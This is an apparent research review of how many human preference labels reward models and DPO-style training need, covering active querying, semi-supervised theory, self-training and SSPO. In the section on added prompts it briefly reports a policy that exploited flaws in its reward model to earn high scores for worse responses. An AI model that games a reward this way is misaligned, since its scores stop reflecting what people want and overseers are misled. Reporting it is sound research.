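Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues analyse an algorithm called AURORA in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023). It keeps a set of all preference functions that fit the existing labels well enough. When a prompt arrives, it lists the responses that at least one of these functions ranks best. If the list has only one response, the algorithm uses it without requesting a label, because the true function is in the set with high probability and, if it is, also ranks that response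 best. If the list has more than one, the algorithm asks a person to compare two responses drawn from it, then removes the functions that no longer fit.

The number of requests stays small if every prompt has a gap of at least Δ between its best response and the next best. If the list has two or more responses, some function in the set must disagree with the true one by at least Δ on some pair. Each such disagreement produces a label, and a simple class of functions allows only a limited number of large disagreements before the labels resolve them. The eluder dimension measures this simplicity. It is roughly the length of the longest sequence of inputs on which each value of the function can still be hard to predict from the earlier values. For linear rewards it is about d. The resulting bound on the number of requests is proportional to 1/Δ² and grows with T only as a power of log T.

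The bound also grows with the cube of the number of possible responses, which makes it useless for free text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) removes that factor for linear rewards. In each round, its algorithm fits the reward weights to the labels collected so far. It then picks one response at random and another that could plausibly have the highest reward, and computes the uncertainty in their reward difference. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, it requests no label and leaves the policy unchanged. Otherwise, it draws a response from the current policy, requests a comparison with the random one, and updates the policy.

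Every label on an uncertain pair reduces the uncertainty in that direction, so there can be at most about d/Γ² requests for a threshold Γ, ignoring logarithms. Ji and colleagues set Γ to about Δ/√d, which is low enough that the remaining error can't hide a gap of Δ. This gives a number of requests of order

$$\frac{d^2}{\Delta^2}$$

which does not depend on T at all. The algorithm has to know Δ in advance, and the paper suggests searching over a grid of values if nobody knows it.

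They also tested a practical version that applies DPO to a 7-billion-parameter model, although the theorem doesn't cover it. It used 32,000 labels from a dataset of about 62,000 labelled pairs and relied on the model's own predictions for the rest. Its average score on six benchmarks was 59.0, against 58.7 for ordinary DPO with all the labels. Halving the labels is useful, but they tested only one dataset size, so we can't tell whether the number of label requests levels off as the pool grows.

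### The gap shrinks as the pool grows

The dependence on 1/Δ² is unavoidable. Sekhari and colleagues prove that for any algorithm with the best possible worst-case loss, there is a problem with A responses and a gap of Δ = √(A/T) on which it must make on the order of A/Δ² = T requests, a constant fraction of all rounds. Their upper and lower bounds match in Δ and T, up to logarithmic factors, but not in A.

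The claim that the number of labels doesn't depend on the size of the pool has a weakness, because Δ in both papers is the smallest gap over all prompts. Adding prompts can lower Δ but never raise it. If the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the smallest of N gaps is about 1/N. For 1,000 prompts, 1/Δ² is then about a million, so the bound allows far more than one label per prompt. The number of requests is independent of T only if Δ stays fixed as T grows, which is implausible for most chatbot data.

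Sekhari and colleagues also prove a version that doesn't need a smallest gap. For any cutoff ε, it counts the rounds T_ε in which the gap is at most ε. Leaving out constants, the number of responses and logarithms, the bound on requests is the smallest value over ε of

$$T_\varepsilon^2+\frac{D^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where D is the eluder dimension. With evenly spread gaps, T_ε is εT, and the best choice of ε gives 2DT. The bound then grows in proportion to the number of prompts and saves nothing. If small gaps are rarer, so that T_ε is ε³T, the bound grows only like √T. Active querying therefore has a strong guarantee for pools of mostly clear-cut prompts and a weak one for pools with many close calls.

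A wrong choice between nearly equal responses does little harm, so a developer can accept any response within ε of the best. This fixed tolerance then replaces the shrinking gap.

### Labels do not have to grow with the policy's samples

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) uses a tolerance in this way. It places an interface between the annotators and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which can then train as if it received numerical rewards. The interface keeps a set of plausible reward functions and one fixed reference sample. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new sample, the interface checks how much the plausible functions disagree about the difference in reward between that sample and the reference. If they nearly agree, the interface returns a value from one of them. If they don't, people compare the two samples many times, and the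 interface converts the share of wins into a reward difference and discards the functions that don't fit it.

Up to logarithms, the number of human comparisons is at most of order

$$\frac{d_R^2}{\alpha^2 g^2}$$

Here d_R is the eluder dimension of the reward functions, α is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible reward differences, and g is the error in rewards that the learning algorithm can tolerate. Neither the number of samples nor a gap appears in the formula, so a policy could train on ten times as many responses without increasing this bound.

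The bound can still be large. With a d_R of 50, a maximum reward difference of 2 and a tolerance of 0.5, the expression comes to about 900,000 before constant factors. The interface also cannot make unrelated prompts informative about each other. When every combination of situation and action has its own reward, d_R is about the number of combinations, and the bound grows with the square of that number. For a chatbot, the method would also need a separate reference response for each prompt, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt.

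Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, reach a similar conclusion for algorithms that update the policy directly. In each phase, their algorithm collects comparisons, estimates the reward, and updates the policy many times using that estimate. If estimating the reward takes about as many comparisons as one policy evaluation takes samples, the ratio of comparisons to samples is about one over the number of updates per phase. In a small simulated environment, their settings used 75,000 comparisons and up to 15 million steps of policy evaluation. The number of comparisons can still be large, because the error bound's reward-estimation term shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons per phase. Halving that term therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons.

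### Why plain DPO cannot use the pool

Saving labels this way requires something that can score new responses without a person. A separate reward model does this, so reinforcement learning can use unlabelled prompts. DPO's loss needs a chosen and a rejected response, which an unlabelled prompt lacks. The policy's behaviour on that prompt may still change, because all prompts share the same network, but plain DPO can't train on it until a person or a model supplies a label.

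A separate reward model might also need fewer labels than DPO. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) finds no such advantage in the simplest linear setting, where both methods estimate the same weights, but does find one when the policy writes its response one token (a short piece of text) at a time. A reward model only has to score the finished response, whereas a DPO policy has to learn how promising each unfinished response is. That depends on the starting model as well as the reward, so the policy's target can be complicated even when the reward is simple.

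To prove this, Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which only k of d features affect the reward of the first token. With a suitable estimator, the reward model's mean squared error shrinks like k·log(d)/n. For DPO, the error of any estimator is at least of order d/n once n is large enough. They cite evidence that k is 4.2% to 7.5% of d in a real reward model with frozen features. At d = 4,096, that would make the reward model 1.6 to 2.9 times as efficient as DPO, ignoring constants.

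However, the estimator that achieves that rate has to search for the best small set of features, which is hard to compute. The efficient alternative guarantees only √(k·log(d)/n). The lower bound for DPO requires n to be at least of order d², and in that range the weaker guarantee is no better than d/n. The theorem therefore shows that an advantage is possible, but not that the computationally efficient method achieves it.

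Their experiment gives more direct support. For each of two kinds of preference, they trained a 774-million-parameter model both as a reward model and with DPO, on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons. The reward model did better than the reward implied by the DPO policy as the number of labels fell.

Shi and colleagues also prove that, even with unlimited data, DPO can outperform RLHF with a separate reward model if the reward model cannot represent the true reward but the policy can represent the best behaviour. If the policy is the weaker of the two, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. Small experiments with partly frozen networks agreed with both predictions.

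### What happened when developers added prompts

Training on unlabelled prompts doesn't necessarily help. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Tülu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model. It compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model. With the same labelled data and no additional prompts, PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across five datasets.

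They then changed the prompts used in PPO without adding labels. The original model solved 46% of the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths. After training on prompts from GSM8K's training set with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the best policy solved 62%. Training on general prompts with a reward model of the same size had reached 58%, so some of that gain would have come without the maths prompts. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, training on maths prompts gave worse results than training on UltraFeedback prompts. The policy could benefit from unfamiliar prompts only if the reward model could score them properly.

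The additional prompts didn't improve overall performance. Ivison and colleagues mixed maths and coding prompts into the general set while keeping its size the same, and the average over 11 benchmarks fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with all four reward models they tried. Using all the prompts without reducing the set brought no further improvement. In a later run with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the mixed prompts lowered the average from 65.8 to 58.9.

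Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran a much larger test at ByteDance. They added five million prompts to an original set of one million, and the policy did not improve. Its test scores peaked after about 3,500 steps and then declined. The reward model rated the responses to about 90% of the new prompts above the reference answers, which were either known solutions or the best of several earlier responses. The team read those responses and found that many were worse than the references and exploited flaws in the reward model. These problems were more common and more severe among responses with higher scores.

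More prompts therefore gave the policy more opportunities to exploit the same errors. Shen and colleagues responded by keeping only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, which were harder and less prone to exploitation, and by training on maths and coding first. Together, these changes raised the overall score by 1.1 points on one of their test sets. They did not test whether more preference labels would have fixed the problem.

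Prompt selection matters even when the reward is reliable. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, used programs to check the answers to maths, science and logic problems. It dropped prompts that the model never solved or already solved more than 80% of the time, because a model learns little when all its responses to a prompt earn the same reward. The paper concluded that progress depended more on this filtering than on the details of the reinforcement learning algorithm.

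A learned reward's errors also change as the policy changes. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) measured this on problems whose answers a program can check, by replacing the program with a frozen learned reward during training. At the start, the learned reward accepted 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points more responses than the program did. After 300 steps, the excess was 4.5 to 5.4 points, because the policy had moved towards responses that the learned reward wrongly accepted. Accuracy on held-out problems still ended level with that of a policy trained using the program, so the additional errors did not visibly reduce accuracy over a run of that length.

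## What unlabelled prompts can add in theory

A reward model doesn't necessarily need more labels when the pool of prompts grows. Statisticians have long studied whether a larger pool can reduce the number of labels needed. They call this semi-supervised learning, which means learning from a few labelled inputs and many unlabelled ones. Most of their theorems are about predicting one label per input. We can apply them to preferences by treating a prompt with two responses as the input and the choice between the responses as the label.

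### Why the pool might add nothing

Suppose one set of parameters, μ, determines which prompts people write and which responses a language model gives, and another set, θ, contains the weights of the true reward. Seeger, in *Input-dependent Regularization of Conditional Density Models*, shows that the probability of the data then splits in two:

$$P(\text{choices, labelled pairs, pool}\mid\theta,\mu)=P(\text{choices}\mid\text{labelled pairs},\theta)\;P(\text{labelled pairs, pool}\mid\mu)$$

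The unlabelled prompts appear only in the factor of the likelihood that contains μ. Adding a million more multiplies the likelihood of every candidate θ by the same number, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ does not change. The same holds for Bayesian inference if θ and μ are independent under the prior, in which case even knowing μ exactly would not change beliefs about the reward.

The split requires that a choice depend only on θ, given the prompt and the responses. The Bradley-Terry model assumes this. The independence of θ and μ is a much stronger assumption, because it means that we can learn nothing about what people like from what they ask about. The argument also assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward. Otherwise there is no correct θ to find, and the best approximation depends on the mix of prompts.

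Even if all of this holds, unlabelled prompts can help a developer choose between reward models. Several rules often fit the labels equally well. Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019) point out in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* that unlabelled inputs can help find the most representative rule.

Ben-David, Lu and Pál, in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, work out how much this helps in a simple case. The learner has to find a cut-off on a line, such as the length above which people reject a response, and the labels contain no errors. Without unlabelled data, the learner can put the cut-off at the longest accepted response. If it knows the distribution of lengths, it can put the cut-off between the longest accepted response and the shortest rejected one, so that half the responses in that range fall on each side. To get an error below 1% with 95% probability, 300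 labels are enough without the distribution and 185 with it.

As the required probability approaches 100%, the ratio approaches 2, and no method that knows the distribution can do appreciably better. The shape of the distribution doesn't matter as long as it is smooth, because stretching the line can make any smooth distribution uniform, and a cut-off on the original line is still a cut-off on the stretched one.

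### How large the saving can be

Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that for any class of rules, knowing the input distribution saves at most a constant factor. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013), in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, largely confirm this for a finite class, where the factor is at most of order the logarithm of the number of rules. (They allow the learner without the distribution to make twice the error.)

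For an infinite class, the limit on the factor is roughly the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs the class can label in every possible way. This is about d for a linear reward model, so the theorem allows a large saving but doesn't show that one exists. If the VC dimension is infinite, the saving can be unlimited. Darnstädt and colleagues construct problems where a fixed number of labels is enough for a learner with a pool, but no fixed number is enough for a learner without a pool.

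Those problems need pools of unlimited size. Göpfert and colleagues prove that a pool whose size depends only on the number of labels can't make an unlearnable problem learnable, because an unlabelled prompt is never worth more than a labelled one. A learner with n + N labelled inputs can ignore N of the labels, so it can do at least as well as a learner with n labelled and N unlabelled inputs.

Suppose the worst-case error with n labelled prompts and no unlabelled ones shrinks like 1/√n. Adding a pool of a million unlabelled prompts to 10,000 labelled ones can then reduce that error by at most a factor of 10, which is what labelling the whole pool would achieve. The pool can change the rate at which the error shrinks only if it grows faster than the number of labels.

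Near-even preferences limit the saving further. Suppose two reward functions differ only on one group of prompts, where people choose the short answer 51% of the time under one function and 49% under the other. The pool is the same in both cases, so a learner needs labels to tell them apart. Göpfert and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that if labels on part of the input space can be arbitrarily close to a coin toss in either direction, the worst-case error can't shrink faster than 1/√n. This holds even for a learner that knows the input distribution exactly.

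Göpfert and colleagues also construct a case in which the unlabelled pool improves the rate. There are two possible inputs, and the probability that an input has label 1 equals the frequency of that input. A learner can then ignore the labels and count the inputs, and n² unlabelled inputs improve the rate from 1/√n to 1/n. This would be like knowing in advance that people prefer whichever style is more common. They call their examples artificial and leave open whether such conditions arise naturally.

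Knowledge of the inputs can also be hard to use. In *Relatively Smart II*, Dughmi and Pour (2026) compare a learner with specialist algorithms, each designed for one input distribution. Their benchmark is the error that a specialist can guarantee with a given number of labels, counting only guarantees that someone could verify from unlabelled data. A learner is relatively smart if it comes within a constant factor of this benchmark on every distribution, without knowing the distribution in advance.

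Without a pool of unlabelled inputs, a learner can need roughly the square of the specialist's number of labels to be relatively smart. With a pool, it needs no more labels than the specialist, but the number of unlabelled inputs has to grow as the square of that number. If the specialist needs 1,000 labels, the learner needs 1,000 labels and on the order of a million unlabelled inputs, rather than on the order of a million labels.

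Nobody has an efficient general way to run that learner. Developers usually train a model by minimising its error on labelled data. Dughmi and Pour prove that a learner that can explore its rules only this way needs either close to the squared number of labels or more than polynomially many minimisations, even if it knows the input distribution exactly. Ordinary training already works with the squared number of labels and no pool, so an efficient general-purpose method gains little from the pool by this measure.

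### When preferences follow clusters of prompts

The pool can save many more labels if the kind of prompt is related to the kind of response people prefer. Suppose it contains factual questions, for which people prefer short answers, and requests for advice, for which they prefer long ones. Each label has a 75% chance of favouring the style that suits the prompt. If the two kinds of prompt form clear clusters in feature space, the developer can find the clusters from the pool alone and needs labels only to learn which style suits each one.

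The developer can label nine pairs from a cluster and take the majority. The majority is wrong if five or more of the nine labels are misleading, which has probability

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.25^{k}\,0.75^{9-k}\approx 0.049$$

So with nine labels per cluster, the wrong style comes out as better about 5% of the time, and with 25 labels, about 0.3% of the time. The calculation is the same for 50 features as for 4,096. A linear reward model with 4,096 features needs at least 65,536 labels for a typical error of 0.5, although it also estimates the size of every reward difference, not only which of two styles is better.

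The developer needs more labels when there are more clusters. Ben-David and colleagues consider k clusters in d dimensions, where every input in a cluster has the same most likely label. Even a learner that knows the clusters needs on the order of (k + ln(1/δ))/ε² labels to come within ε of the lowest possible error with probability at least 1 − δ. A learner without unlabelled inputs needs at most on the order of (kd + ln(1/δ))/ε², so knowing the clusters reduces the number of labels by at most a factor of about d. A saving near that size would matter a great deal to a developer with thousands of features, although Ben-David and colleagues present the result as a limitation.

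The seed set also contains prompts, so it may be enough to identify the clusters without the pool. Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, find that for any fixed distance between clusters, the pool stops helping once there are enough labels. According to Göpfert and colleagues' summary of this result, the pool can improve the rate only if the distance is between roughly N^(−1/d) and n^(−1/d). Below that range, the clusters are too close to separate even with the pool, and above it the seed set is enough.

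With 10,000 labels and a million prompts, the range is 0.001 to 0.01 in two dimensions, on a scale where each feature runs from 0 to 1, but only 0.76 to 0.83 in 50 dimensions. These figures leave out constants, but they suggest that a pool 100 times the size of the seed set makes little difference in a space with many dimensions. The pretrained representation may also have already separated the kinds of prompt, in which case a few labelled examples could be enough to find them.

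### When the clusters do not match preferences

Clusters can also mislead. Suppose the pool divides most clearly into English and Spanish prompts, but half the prompts in each language are requests for advice, which need a different style from the rest. A developer who chooses one style per cluster will get half the prompts wrong, however many labels they collect.

A partial mismatch is harder to notice. Suppose the opposite style is better for 20% of the prompts in each cluster. The chance that a label favours the cluster's main style falls from 75% to 65%, and the majority of nine labels is wrong 17% of the time instead of 5%. Even when the majority is right, the chosen style is wrong for 20% of the prompts, however many labels the developer collects. A reward model that ignored the clusters and learned from all the features could avoid this error with enough labels.

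Ben-David and colleagues show that putting the boundary where the pool is thinnest, as several semi-supervised methods do, can add errors even when every cluster has a single label. In one example, two bell-shaped clusters lie on a line, one twice as wide as the other. Because the widths differ, the boundary at the thinnest point has an error rate of 10.7%, against 8.5% for the best boundary. (The paper prints 0.21 and 0.17, which add the error rates of the two clusters instead of averaging them.) In another of their examples, the error is almost twice the minimum. If two clusters of equal width overlap enough to form a single peak, the best boundary runs through the densest part of the pool.

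A larger unlabelled pool usually makes a wrong assumption more harmful. Seeger explains that when a rigid assumption links θ to μ, more unlabelled data determines μ more precisely and so rules out more values of θ. If the assumption is wrong, the true θ may be among the values ruled out, and a small seed set can't restore it. Seeger therefore recommends rigid assumptions only when they are more or less beyond question.

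### Low-dimensional structure

Feature differences may also occupy far fewer dimensions than the representation has. If they lie in a linear subspace, the unlabelled pool adds little. For example, if the subspace has 50 dimensions, 50 labelled pairs with linearly independent feature differences already span it, and a fit that penalises large weights gives no weight to any direction outside it.

Unlabelled prompts may help more when the data have curved structure. On a surface shaped like a rolled-up sheet, two points can be close together in feature space but far apart along the sheet, and tracing the sheet may take many more points than the seed set contains. Göpfert and colleagues cite tasks that are learnable if we know the input distribution exactly but not with labels alone. Those results overstate what a developer could gain, because a finite pool of unlabelled prompts can't make an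 unlearnable task learnable.

In *Semi-supervised linear regression with missing covariates*, Risebrow and Berrett (2026) prove that unlabelled data can lower the effective dimension when some labelled samples lack some features. Suppose 1,000 labelled samples have all 1,000 features and another 100,000 lack the last 50. Making full use of the incomplete samples requires an estimate of how the missing features relate to the others, which a large unlabelled set provides. If the weights and the noise are of similar size, the squared error falls from order 1,000/1,000 to order 50/1,000.

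This rarely applies to reward models, which compute their features from the text of the prompt and responses. Features would be missing only if part of the record were missing, such as an earlier part of the conversation. Risebrow and Berrett also review earlier work on data with no missing features, which shows that in low dimensions, unlabelled data can help estimate a linear model's weights only if the model is misspecified. There are exceptions in high dimensions.

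### When the reward model is misspecified

Suppose the reward model has only one weight, which rewards short answers, and can't distinguish factual questions from requests for advice. People choose the short answer 75% of the time on factual questions and 25% of the time on requests for advice. If 80% of prompts are factual, short answers win 65% of comparisons, and the best-fitting reward difference is ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62, in favour of short answers. If only 20% are factual, the difference is 0.62 in favour of long answers. The best fit therefore depends on the mix of prompts, which a developer can measure much more precisely from the pool than from the seed set.

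Sokolovska, Cappé and Yvon (2008), in *The Asymptotics of Semi-Supervised Learning in Discriminative Probabilistic Models*, show how to use this knowledge in logistic regression. They weight each labelled input by its true frequency divided by the number of times it appears in the sample. In large samples, no estimator does better. The improvement over ordinary logistic regression comes from the term

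$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta(z)-\sigma(\theta^\top z))^2\,zz^\top\big]$$

where η(z) is the true probability of the choice and σ(θᵀz) is the probability under the best fit. If the model is correct, this term is zero and the pool contributes nothing. In the example with 80% factual prompts, it accounts for 0.04 of a total of 0.2275, so the weighting reduces the variance of the estimate by 18%. Collecting 21% more labels would have the same effect. Adding a second weight, so that the reward model can treat the two kinds of prompt differently, would help far more.

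Sokolovska and colleagues tested the method on a simulated task with 220 possible inputs. The best logistic model had an error rate of 9.4%, against 1.7% for the best possible rule, so the model was severely misspecified. The weighted estimator did better than ordinary logistic regression with more than 1,000 labels, but sometimes did worse with 50 to 100.

Free text makes the method harder to apply. If every pair is unique, all the weights are equal and the method reduces to ordinary logistic regression. A developer would have to group the prompts, perhaps by topic, and weight the groups. Weighting is most useful when the seed set and the pool contain different mixes of prompts. If half the labels are on factual questions but 80% of the pool is factual, the unweighted fit is zero. Weights of 1.6 for factual questions and 0.4 for requests for advice bring it back to 0.62.

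### What carries over to pairwise choices

The likelihood splits the same way for any kind of label, and the argument about ignoring labels also applies to any kind. The theorem by Sokolovska and colleagues covers the linear Bradley-Terry model if the number of possible pairs is finite. But the limits that Darnstädt and colleagues prove, and the results on relatively smart learning, assume that some rule in the class fits every label, and noisy choices violate that assumption. Ben-David and colleagues allow noise in some theorems, but only for simple rules on a line. None of these papers proves a version for Bradley-Terry choices.

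Clustering pairs also requires care, because swapping the two responses in a pair reverses both their feature difference and the choice. Every pair with feature difference z therefore has a mirror image at −z with the opposite label. Clusters in the unlabelled pool may show that responses differ mainly in length, but at least one label is needed to learn whether people prefer longer answers.

Clustering single responses into good and bad ones has a different problem. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of each prompt's scores, so a single threshold for all prompts may fail to separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones. A method that labels single responses needs a further assumption, such as the separation between reward distributions in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025). *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a penalty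 that pulls the average score of each labelled pair towards zero.

*Prediction-Powered Regression via Calibration* (Su, Zhou and Huang, 2026) shows that in regression, where the label is a number, extra unlabelled inputs don't improve the rate at which the worst-case error shrinks as labels are added. With n labelled inputs, the worst-case mean squared error shrinks no faster than n^(−2β/(2β+p)), where p is the number of features and β measures the smoothness of the function. At that rate, with ten features and β = 2, halving the error takes about 11 times as many labels.

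Pseudo-labels, which are labels that a model assigns, can improve on the limit. Su and colleagues prove this for cases where the relationship between pseudo-labels and true labels is smooth enough to be easier to learn than the original function. A reward model trained on the seed set can't beat the limit by labelling the pool itself, because this still uses only the seed set and the pool. That restriction doesn't apply to an AI judge, a language model that compares responses in place of a person, if it has learned about people's preferences from other data.

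## Labelling the pool with the reward model's own predictions

Developers can also train a reward model on the seed set, use it to label the pool, and then train it on those pseudo-labels. This adds no new human judgement, so any improvement has to come from how the pool's responses are distributed, or from what the pretrained model had already learned or the writers of those responses already knew.

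### Self-training

The basic method, self-training, is a loop:

1. Fit the reward model to the seed set.
2. Take two responses to each prompt in the pool and compute the probability that people prefer the first.
3. If the more probable choice has a probability of at least 0.8, or some other threshold, record it as a pseudo-label. Otherwise leave the pair out.
4. Train the reward model on the seed set and the pseudo-labels together.
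5. Return to step 2 with the new model, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

Step 3 rounds each probability to a definite choice, and without that rounding the loop would do nothing. Suppose the model scores one response 2 points higher than the other, which means an 88% probability that the response is preferred. Training the model to predict 88% would change nothing because it already does, but training it to predict 100% widens the gap between the scores.

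Widening the difference between the two rewards is no use in itself, because the model already ranked that pair in the same order. It can help with other pairs because the model scores them with the same weights. Suppose the seed set teaches the model that correct answers beat incorrect ones, and in the pool, correct answers also tend to show their working. Training on the confident pairs then raises the weight on shown working, which the model can use to rank answers whose correctness it can't judge. As with the cluster assumption, this helps only if the features that occur together in the confident pairs also correlate with people's preferences elsewhere.

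He, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the loop to language models in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* and called the method SSRM. They took about 700,000 labelled pairs from eight public datasets, kept a fraction of the labels and hid the rest. Their reward models take both responses as input together and predict which one people prefer. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.

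| Model | Labels kept | Seed set only | After three rounds | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 175,000 | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43,750 | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |

Training on the pseudo-labels recovered 76% of the gap between training on the seed set and training on the full labels for Gemma, and 88% for Llama 3. These models are several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The conditions also favoured pseudo-labelling, because the pool came from the same datasets as the seed set, and the smaller of the two seed sets was about as large as HelpSteer3-Preference. The models also trained on the human labels again in each round, so part of the gain may come from those extra passes.

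The gains were uneven. On the benchmark's "Chat Hard" category, Gemma's accuracy was 36.0% after training on the seed set, which is worse than guessing, and three rounds of self-training on pseudo-labels did not improve it (35.7%). He and colleagues attribute this to length: the preferred answers tend to be long in the ordinary chat category and short in the hard one, and a small model struggles to satisfy both.

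Spread Preference Annotation (SPA), another early method, generates the responses as well as the labels. As *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* describes it, the policy generates several responses to each new prompt, ranks them by its own DPO reward, trains on the ranked responses and repeats. The pool's responses and the errors in their pseudo-labels therefore change as the policy changes.

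### Confirmation bias

Self-training can make a reward model confident in a chance error from the seed set, a problem that researchers call confirmation bias. Suppose people prefer a short, precise answer to a long, vague one 60% of the time, but the annotator chose the long answer in four of the five such pairs in the seed set. The chance of at least four such choices is about 9%, so a seed set that covers many kinds of pair will probably contain a few errors like this.

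A model fitted to those five labels gives the long answer a probability of 80%, just enough to pass the threshold. If the pool contains 1,000 similar pairs, the model gives them all pseudo-labels favouring the long answer. Now 1,004 of the 1,005 labels favour the long answer, and refitting on them raises the model's estimate to 99.9%.

The error is now much harder to correct. Without the pool, about 15 more human labels on such pairs would bring the estimate back to 50%, on average. With the pseudo-labels, it takes about 500 to bring the estimate down to 80%, the point at which the pseudo-labelled pairs start to drop out of the training set. The confidence threshold doesn't prevent this, because the confidence comes from the model that made the error.

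Giving the human labels more weight limits the overconfidence. Suppose the training loss gives 70% of its weight to the seed set and 30% to the pseudo-labels, and these pairs make up the same share of both sets. The estimate then rises from 80% to 86% instead of 99.9%. Self-training also doesn't always make a model overconfident. He et al. found that Gemma's predicted probabilities matched the hidden labels more closely after three rounds than before, particularly at high confidence.

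For problems with checkable answers, such as maths problems, a developer can have a model attempt each unlabelled problem many times and use the most common final answer as the pseudo-label. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time and no single wrong answer appears in more than 10% of attempts. With 64 attempts, the correct answer will almost always be the most common, even though most attempts are wrong, because the wrong attempts are spread across several answers. The developer can also measure how often the most common answer is correct on a small set of problems with known answers. The method still fails on problems where most attempts make the same mistake. By contrast, a preference comparison has only two possible outcomes, so all the wrong predictions for a pair agree with each other and can outvote the right ones.

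### One threshold for every response

*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* introduced SSPO, a method for a pool with only one response per prompt. Developers have a lot of such data because they fine-tune language models on example answers before collecting preferences. Since there is no second response, SSPO compares each response's reward with a threshold.

Like DPO, SSPO trains the policy directly. It takes its reward from SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't need a copy of the starting model:

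$$r(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives the response, |y| is the response's length in tokens, and β is 10, so the reward is ten times the average log-probability per token.

At each training step, SSPO collects the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses in a batch of labelled pairs. It turns each set of rewards into a smooth curve by placing a small bell curve on every reward and averaging them, a technique called kernel density estimation. It then searches for the threshold δ that minimises

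$$\tfrac12 P(\text{chosen reward}<\delta)+\tfrac12 P(\text{rejected reward}>\delta)$$

This is the share of responses that fall on the wrong side of the threshold if the two kinds are equally common. To keep the threshold from jumping between batches, SSPO uses a moving average that gives the previous value 95% of the weight.

A pool response with a reward above δ counts as a good one and pays a loss of −log σ(r − δ). Any other counts as a bad one and pays −log σ(δ − r). SSPO does not leave out uncertain responses, as the basic loop does. It relies on a schedule to keep early mistakes from spreading. The total loss gives a weight of γ to the labelled pairs and 1 − γ to the pool, where

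$$\gamma=\max\!\left(\frac{n}{n+N},\;e^{-\lambda\tau}\right)$$

and τ counts the training steps. With 611 comparisons and 20,786 pool responses, the lowest possible weight for the labelled pairs is 2.9%. At λ = 0.001, the value for the main experiment, their weight would fall from 100% to 37% after 1,000 steps and reach the minimum after about 3,600.

### What the separation theorem requires

SSPO's main theorem gives conditions under which one threshold separates every chosen response in the seed set from every rejected one. It treats the two sets of rewards as independent samples with means μ_w and μ_l and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. If both have unit variance, a separating threshold exists with probability at least 1 − α when

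$$2n\,e^{-t^2/2}\le\alpha\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu_w-\mu_l\ge 2t$$

For 611 pairs and 95% confidence, t must be at least √(2 ln 24,440), or about 4.5, so the mean rewards of the chosen and rejected responses must be about nine standard deviations apart. If the rewards are normal and independent, a model that separates them this well would misorder about one pair in ten billion.

Real reward models are far from meeting this condition. Under the same assumptions, a model that orders 75% of pairs correctly has means 0.95 standard deviations apart, and the best threshold puts 32% of individual responses on the wrong side. The condition also becomes stricter as the seed set grows, because every additional response must fall on the right side. With 61,135 pairs, the means must be almost 11 standard deviations apart.

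The theorem also applies only to the labelled responses, not to those in the pool, which may come from different prompts and writers. The algorithm can still work, because it picks the least bad threshold and doesn't need a perfect one. But the evidence that it works then has to come from experiments.

### Preferences or imitation

The main experiment used Mistral 7B, 611 comparisons from UltraFeedback and 20,786 responses from UltraChat, a dataset of example conversations. It measured the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which is how often GPT-4 Turbo prefers the policy's answer to a reference answer, after an adjustment for length. SSPO reached 26.7%. SPA, the best of six other methods, reached 18.2% with the same comparisons and 19.1% with ten times as many.

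The advantage was smaller elsewhere. On Llama 3 8B with 611 comparisons, SSPO scored 14.8% and SSRM 14.9%, though SSPO led by four points with 6,113 comparisons. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of ten, Mistral scored 7.7 with both SSPO and SPA when trained on 611 comparisons.

SSPO might have done well on Mistral because its pseudo-labels captured people's preferences, or because it trained on 20,786 well-written answers that most of the other methods didn't use. Raising the reward of a pool response means raising its probability, which ordinary fine-tuning on example answers also does. An experiment in the appendix separates the two explanations by adding ordinary fine-tuning on the whole pool to DPO and to SimPO, without pseudo-labels.

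| Method | 611 comparisons | 6,113 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO without the pool | 13.2% | 18.1% |
| SimPO plus imitation | 25.1% | 27.3% |
| DPO without the pool | 17.0% | 18.0% |
| DPO plus imitation | 26.5% | 29.5% |
| SSPO | 26.7% | 30.0% |

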